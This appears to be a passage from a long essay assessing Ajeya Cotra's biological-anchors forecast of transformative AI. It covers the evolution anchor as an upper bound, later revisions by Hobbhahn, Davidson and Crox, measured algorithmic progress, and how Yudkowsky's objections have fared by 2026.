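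General uncertainty does not support Cotra's date either. Another character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says that anyone unsure of their own view should move towards Open Philanthropy's, because its probabilities are more spread out. Yudkowsky replies with an even wider forecast, whose median is 50,000 years away and which implies about 99% confidence that nobody will build a strong AI in the next thousand years. A wide distribution can therefore imply great confidence about the near future, and we would need a reason to trust the anchors before treating a distribution centred on 2050 as the neutral starting point.

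### Is evolution's total an upper bound?

The best candidate for a soft upper bound is the total computation of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP, because natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer. Cotra thought engineers could search more efficiently, with smaller populations and clearer tests of ability, and Karnofsky also thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. The bound holds only if 10^41 FLOP covers everything needed to rerun evolution, and if the rerun would probably produce human-level intelligence again.

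Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* accepts that repeating evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as a person, but objects that Cotra counted only the computation done by nervous systems. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulation must also compute the animal's world, just as a program learning Go by playing must keep track of the board. Sempere did not know how detailed that world would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs around 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while simulating the weather and climate alone can occupy a £1.2 billion supercomputer running at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

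One reader of the post pointed out that Cotra's estimate already includes 10^25 FLOP per simulated second for nervous systems, so another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, the extra computation would provide about 10^12 FLOP/s for each 10-by-10-metre square, roughly the power of a good graphics card. The reader thought this would probably be enough for detailed physics, especially on a smaller planet with the computation concentrated where the animals are.

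If each of the roughly 10^21 worms needed its own detailed surroundings, giving each one even a modest graphics card would multiply the total by about ten million. The reader doubted that the worms mattered that much. Others pointed out that neighbouring squares would have to interact, that simple organisms solve hard problems without neurons (through their immune systems, for example), and that simulating physics may not get cheaper as quickly as training neural networks does. But much of an animal's environment consists of other animals, whose brains Cotra had already counted.

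In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to settle the question in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* by finding the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up after about 20 hours because they could not tell how detailed or large the world should be, or which species they could leave out.

Ahuja and Schmidt then turned to estimates meant to cover the whole Earth. A blogger called Meandering Moose had estimated that simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom, at one FLOP per atom per second, would take 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that one FLOP was probably far too little for an atom, but also that many of the atoms were irrelevant to intelligence.

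The forecaster Ege Erdil had instead estimated evolution's computation from the Earth's energy budget, which is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at a temperature close to that of outer space, this budget allows about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then greatly reduced that figure because the Earth is warmer than space, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, most of the energy played no part in evolution, and a single FLOP takes hundreds of erasures. That left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

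Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with human efficiency. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight supported less computation than a joule used by a person, so assuming human efficiency should still give an upper bound. They got about 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the whole body's energy consumption and 6 × 10^40 using the brain's alone. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks. At 20 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Applying that rate to Erdil's energy budget for a billion years gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, so getting a total of 6 × 10^40 requires a further reduction by a factor of more than a million, perhaps to exclude sunlight that living things never used. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that converting energy into FLOP may be fundamentally flawed. Their method also doesn't answer Sempere's objection, because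 simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself.

Jennifer Lin raised another difficulty in a review of Cotra's report. Besides tuning brains of a fixed design, evolution varied how they were wired, how they changed during life and how their cells influenced one another. Using 10^41 FLOP on the architectures of 2020 would not explore those possibilities, and Lin thought researchers did not yet know how to specify them.

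Even a complete rerun of evolution might not produce intelligence. Observers can exist only where intelligence has evolved, so its evolution on Earth is little evidence of how likely it was. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Human evolution may have included several "hard steps", each unlikely to happen while the Earth remained habitable. In that case, intelligence evolved here through extraordinary luck, and the same amount of computation would probably not be enough a second time.

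In the median scenario of economist Robin Hanson's model, one civilisation that spreads through space arises for every 10^20 planets. Repeating the Earth's evolution 10^20 times would take 10^61 FLOP. But when the steps must happen in order, one long search needs much less computation than many short ones. With six hard steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly as the sixth power of the time available, so a search about 2,000 times longer would offset odds of one in 10^20. Erdil combined Hanson's model with this kind of reasoning and concluded that the correction was probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise the bound to at most 10^47 FLOP.

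Erdil also gave an argument for making no correction. In Hanson's model the hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, which would put the last one around 300 million years ago. Erdil thought the abilities most relevant to general intelligence had appeared within the last 10 million years, too quickly to include a hard step. The luck would then have come earlier, in developments that engineers may not need to repeat. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, both results depend heavily on Hanson's model.

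A higher bound would change Cotra's forecast only modestly, since she gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. It could matter more to someone with no other evidence. In the discussion of Karnofsky's reply, one participant suggested spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between existing training runs and the bound. If there are 20, each gets 5%, and if there are 40, each gets 2.5%, so doubling the number halves the chance that the next tenfold increase will be enough. Another participant objected that the amount of computation a blind evolutionary search needs has no clear bearing on how much a different method needs. Whether a larger neural network succeeds depends on how neural networks improve with scale, and the bound could change greatly without affecting that.

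## How has the forecast fared since 2020?

Nobody can score Cotra's median date of 2052 yet, but six years of data show that she badly underestimated algorithmic progress, one of the growth rates behind that date. Cotra and others who revised her calculation arrived at earlier dates.

### Revised dates

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reran the calculation with his own inputs. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every 1.3 to 1.6 years, against Cotra's 2 to 3.5. He also assumed that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computation per second, while Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. That change alone lowers the neural-network anchors by a factor of several hundred. His median forecast for transformative AI was 2036. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective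 by the blogger Scott Alexander, Hobbhahn also thought Cotra's forecast was overconfident because she had used single numbers for the halving times instead of probability distributions. By the end of 2023 his median for human-level AI was 2030 or earlier.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, a change she attributed more to further thought and conversation than to events. She had lowered her bar for transformative AI to an AI that could automate AI research. She also found short training horizons more plausible because a model might not need meta-learning.

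In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a successor model by Tom Davidson. In it, AI systems speed up AI research as they improve, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson still assumed that developers would reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up existing machine learning, without a new paradigm.

In her forecasts for 2026, Cotra gave probabilities for that year instead of a new median. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of December, meaning that the leading company could fire its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance that an AI would outperform the best human expert in every field. About a month later, AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reported that she had already found her predictions for software agents too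 low.

### Growth in effective compute

The main diagnosis comes from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, *Takeoff speeds update*, which replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander applied it to Cotra. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress ran at about 3-fold a year, where they had expected 1.3-fold. (Crox's own text gives a wider gap for Davidson's model, about 12-fold against 2.5-fold.)

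Over six years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, while growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by about 1.5 million, which is about 700 times as much. Algorithms account for a factor of about 150 in that gap, and physical computation accounts for a factor of about 5.

Even this may be too harsh on Cotra's hardware and spending forecasts. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, which at her prices would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run that year, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Her forecast was close partly by luck, since she left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

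Cotra's spending forecast looks worse from 2025 onwards. She expected budgets to double every two years from then on, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, compared with the 32% implied by her halving time for the price of computation.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the computation required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

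Crox based that cut on an extrapolation from existing AI systems, not on biology. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024, trained on about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then extrapolated to full automation using Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox admits that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with evidence, and it brings the date forward at least as much as the growth rates do.

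Crox also doubts that the fast growth can last. Physical computation can keep growing at its present pace only until about 2030, after which each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models.

### Why the algorithmic rate was too low

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. They retrained six published networks until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra knew of one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress across several fields, a 2013 survey by Katja Grace. She did not examine it in detail, but Christiano told her it was consistent with the required computation halving every 13 to 36 months.

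Cotra then slowed her assumed rate of algorithmic progress, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her assumptions.

The study accounts for more of the error than her adjustment does. At the study's rate of 1.7-fold a year, six years of progress amount to a factor of about 24. Her slower rate gives about 5, and 3-fold a year gives about 730. Alexander explains the study's low rate by saying that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, whereas methods at the frontier of AI still had a lot of room to improve.

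In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky had objected to the assumption that computation needs halve every two to three years by applying it to the past. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the methods of 2006 should be able to reproduce the AI of 2021 with 50 times the computation. A programmer using methods from 2006, when researchers had barely begun to train networks with many layers, should be able to match professional Go players with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program. Techniques from before the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, should be able to match the language model GPT-2 with about twice its computation. Yudkowsky found both implausible.

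Later evidence on the Transformer supports him. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) describes an experiment comparing a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design for processing text. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a gap of more than 20,000-fold, but the experiment tested no LSTM above 10^17.

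Replacing Cotra's rate with a faster one doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection. At 3-fold a year, a decade of progress reduces the computation needed by a factor of 59,000, but even 59,000 times as much computation might not have produced a strong Go player from the methods of 2006. A steady rate describes how quickly the computation needed for a known result falls, and it works less well for results that older methods could not reach with any realistic amount of computation.

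Researchers also disagree about how fast algorithms are improving now. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a far higher rate of decline in the compute needed to match what the best models have already done. Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

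The estimates differ so much because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly. Ho also thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text generated by other models. If most of the gain instead came from a few designs that work better at large scale, as the LSTM comparison suggests, algorithmic progress partly depends on growth in physical computation. Cotra and her successors multiply the two as if they were independent, which would then be only an approximation.

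### Today's training runs against the anchors

Grok 4's training run is the largest for which Epoch AI has published a compute figure, but companies have probably done larger ones. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the training compute of the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the most likely example. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, when GPT-3 took somewhat more than 10^23 FLOP.

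In physical terms, such a run exceeds the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years and slightly exceeds Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^27. It is below the final lifetime median of 10^28 and every other anchor's median.

Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison must also adjust the 2026 run upward for six years of algorithmic progress. The conversions below are rough calculations from the rates already given, not published estimates.

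| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over six years | The 2026 run in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Anchor medians passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 5 | 6 × 10^27 | None |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's rate, used by Crox) | 730 | 9 × 10^29 | Lifetime |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 1,000,000 | 10^33 | Lifetime, short horizon |

Training compute has therefore probably passed the lifetime anchor and may have passed the short-horizon anchor. The genome anchor, at 3 × 10^33 FLOP, is slightly out of reach even at the fastest rate in the table. The medium-horizon network needs about 20 times as much compute as the 2026 run at the 10-fold rate, 30,000 times as much at the 3-fold rate and five million times as much at Cotra's own rate. The long-horizon and evolution anchors are much further away.

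David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's retrospective, raised a problem with any such conversion, and Alexander passed it on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra judged how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If her requirement does not describe the algorithms of 2020, nobody can say how many years of progress to subtract from it.

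AI has not met Cotra's economic definition, which requires the world economy to double every two and a half years, or grow by about 32% a year. It is still growing at around 3%. AI companies' revenue has risen quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together earning about $30 billion a year, well above the $17 billion Cotra had predicted a year earlier, but still a tiny share of a world economy of more than $100 trillion.

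The effect on AI research is larger. By one measure, in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 2% of working days in spring 2025 and about 8% a year later. Faster research could bring a transformative model closer long before the speedup is visible in economic growth.

The absence of a transformative model so far counts against the lifetime anchor, because if that anchor were right, somebody would probably have trained one by now. This matters little for the headline date, since Alexander found that removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with a medium horizon barely changes the forecast. The high and low anchors roughly cancel. Cotra gave the three anchors that require the least compute a combined 35% of the probability and the medium-horizon network the next 30%, so the halfway point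 falls within that network's range.

It is therefore reasonable to test the growth rates on the medium-horizon anchor alone. If training runs grew 10.7-fold a year from the 2026 run's 9 × 10^29 FLOP, in 2020 terms, they would reach the anchor's median of 3 × 10^34 around the end of 2030. But Cotra allowed algorithms to improve only a thousandfold on this anchor by 2100, and at 3-fold a year they would reach that limit by about 2026. If the limit held, all further growth would have to come from physical computation, and runs would reach the median in about 2034. Both dates are much earlier than 2052, and neither requires a different estimate of the brain.

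*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to treating the cancellation as a point in the method's favour. It argues that if a forecaster's extreme cases make no sense, their balancing out is no reason to trust the cases in the middle. It considers the evolution anchor such a case, since the computation done by individual worms has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. This is a fair objection to Alexander's defence, but it doesn't show that the medium-horizon estimate is wrong.

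### Training horizons and task horizons

Alexander also argues that the short-horizon anchor is "ruled out" because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not transformative. This confuses the length of the tasks a system can do with the horizon length used in the anchor.

Cotra's effective horizon length concerns how soon a model gets useful feedback in training. METR, the research organisation where Cotra now works, measures a task time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts. The longest time horizon doubled every 212 days on average between 2019 and 2025. In early 2026 it went from about 5 hours to 12 in ten weeks, according to AI Productivity.

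A model can have a short training horizon and a long task horizon. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, which gives them a signal almost immediately, but they can complete programming tasks that take a person most of a day. METR's results therefore suggest that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra expected, which favours the short-horizon anchor. The evidence is hard to interpret because companies now add reinforcement learning, in which a model may have to finish a whole problem before it receives a reward. This gives those stages of training longer horizons, and companies do not publish enough to calculate a model's average training horizon.

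Some later forecasters base their estimates on METR's measurements of AI task horizons instead of on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the original AI Futures Model used task horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder". An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

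### Yudkowsky's predictions

In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size Cotra had calculated for a brain, would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has run that experiment, because developers kept changing the design as they scaled it up. The closest evidence is GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a widespread view that the model was disappointing. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 and, as Epoch AI explains, focused on training a smaller model further.

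This looks more like a slowdown than a ceiling. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while models without this ability have gained 6. Enlarging the older kind of model still helps, but developers have made faster gains with reasoning models.

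Yudkowsky also predicted that new methods would overtake Cotra's calculation. His test was fairly easy to pass, because even a modest change within deep learning would count if it cut the computation needed by more than half every two years. The measured reduction of about threefold a year passes it. His example was mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of a network for each input. He did not expect it to succeed, but it has become a standard technique, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the saving from a typical version at threefold.

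He also had in mind a larger change, an approach that would use computation in a way Cotra had not imagined. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that reasoning at run time is such an approach. Earlier GPT generations each took about a hundred times more training compute than the one before, whereas GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with at most about ten times more. A commenter replied that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, and that reinforcement learning is at least a thousand times less efficient than ordinary training on text. Alexander doesn't count run-time reasoning as a new paradigm either.

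Run-time reasoning fits part of Yudkowsky's description. Cotra counted only the computation used in training, and a reasoning model gets some of its performance from computation done afterwards. Epoch AI found that reasoning improved performance on some benchmarks as much as the Transformer had. But reasoning models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and a forecaster can express much of the gain as a reduction in the training compute needed.

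Reasoning models also can't be the main reason Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was too low. They appeared more than four years after her report, and Ho notes that existing estimates of algorithmic progress leave out much of the gain from reasoning training. Ordinary training had already improved much faster than she assumed.

Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, so his case for an earlier date did not depend on a new paradigm. Alexander thinks events have borne this out through the first route. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* goes further and declares Yudkowsky right and Cotra wrong. That verdict now looks correct about the direction of the error, but nobody can compare the accuracy of their dates, because transformative AI has not arrived and Yudkowsky named no median year.
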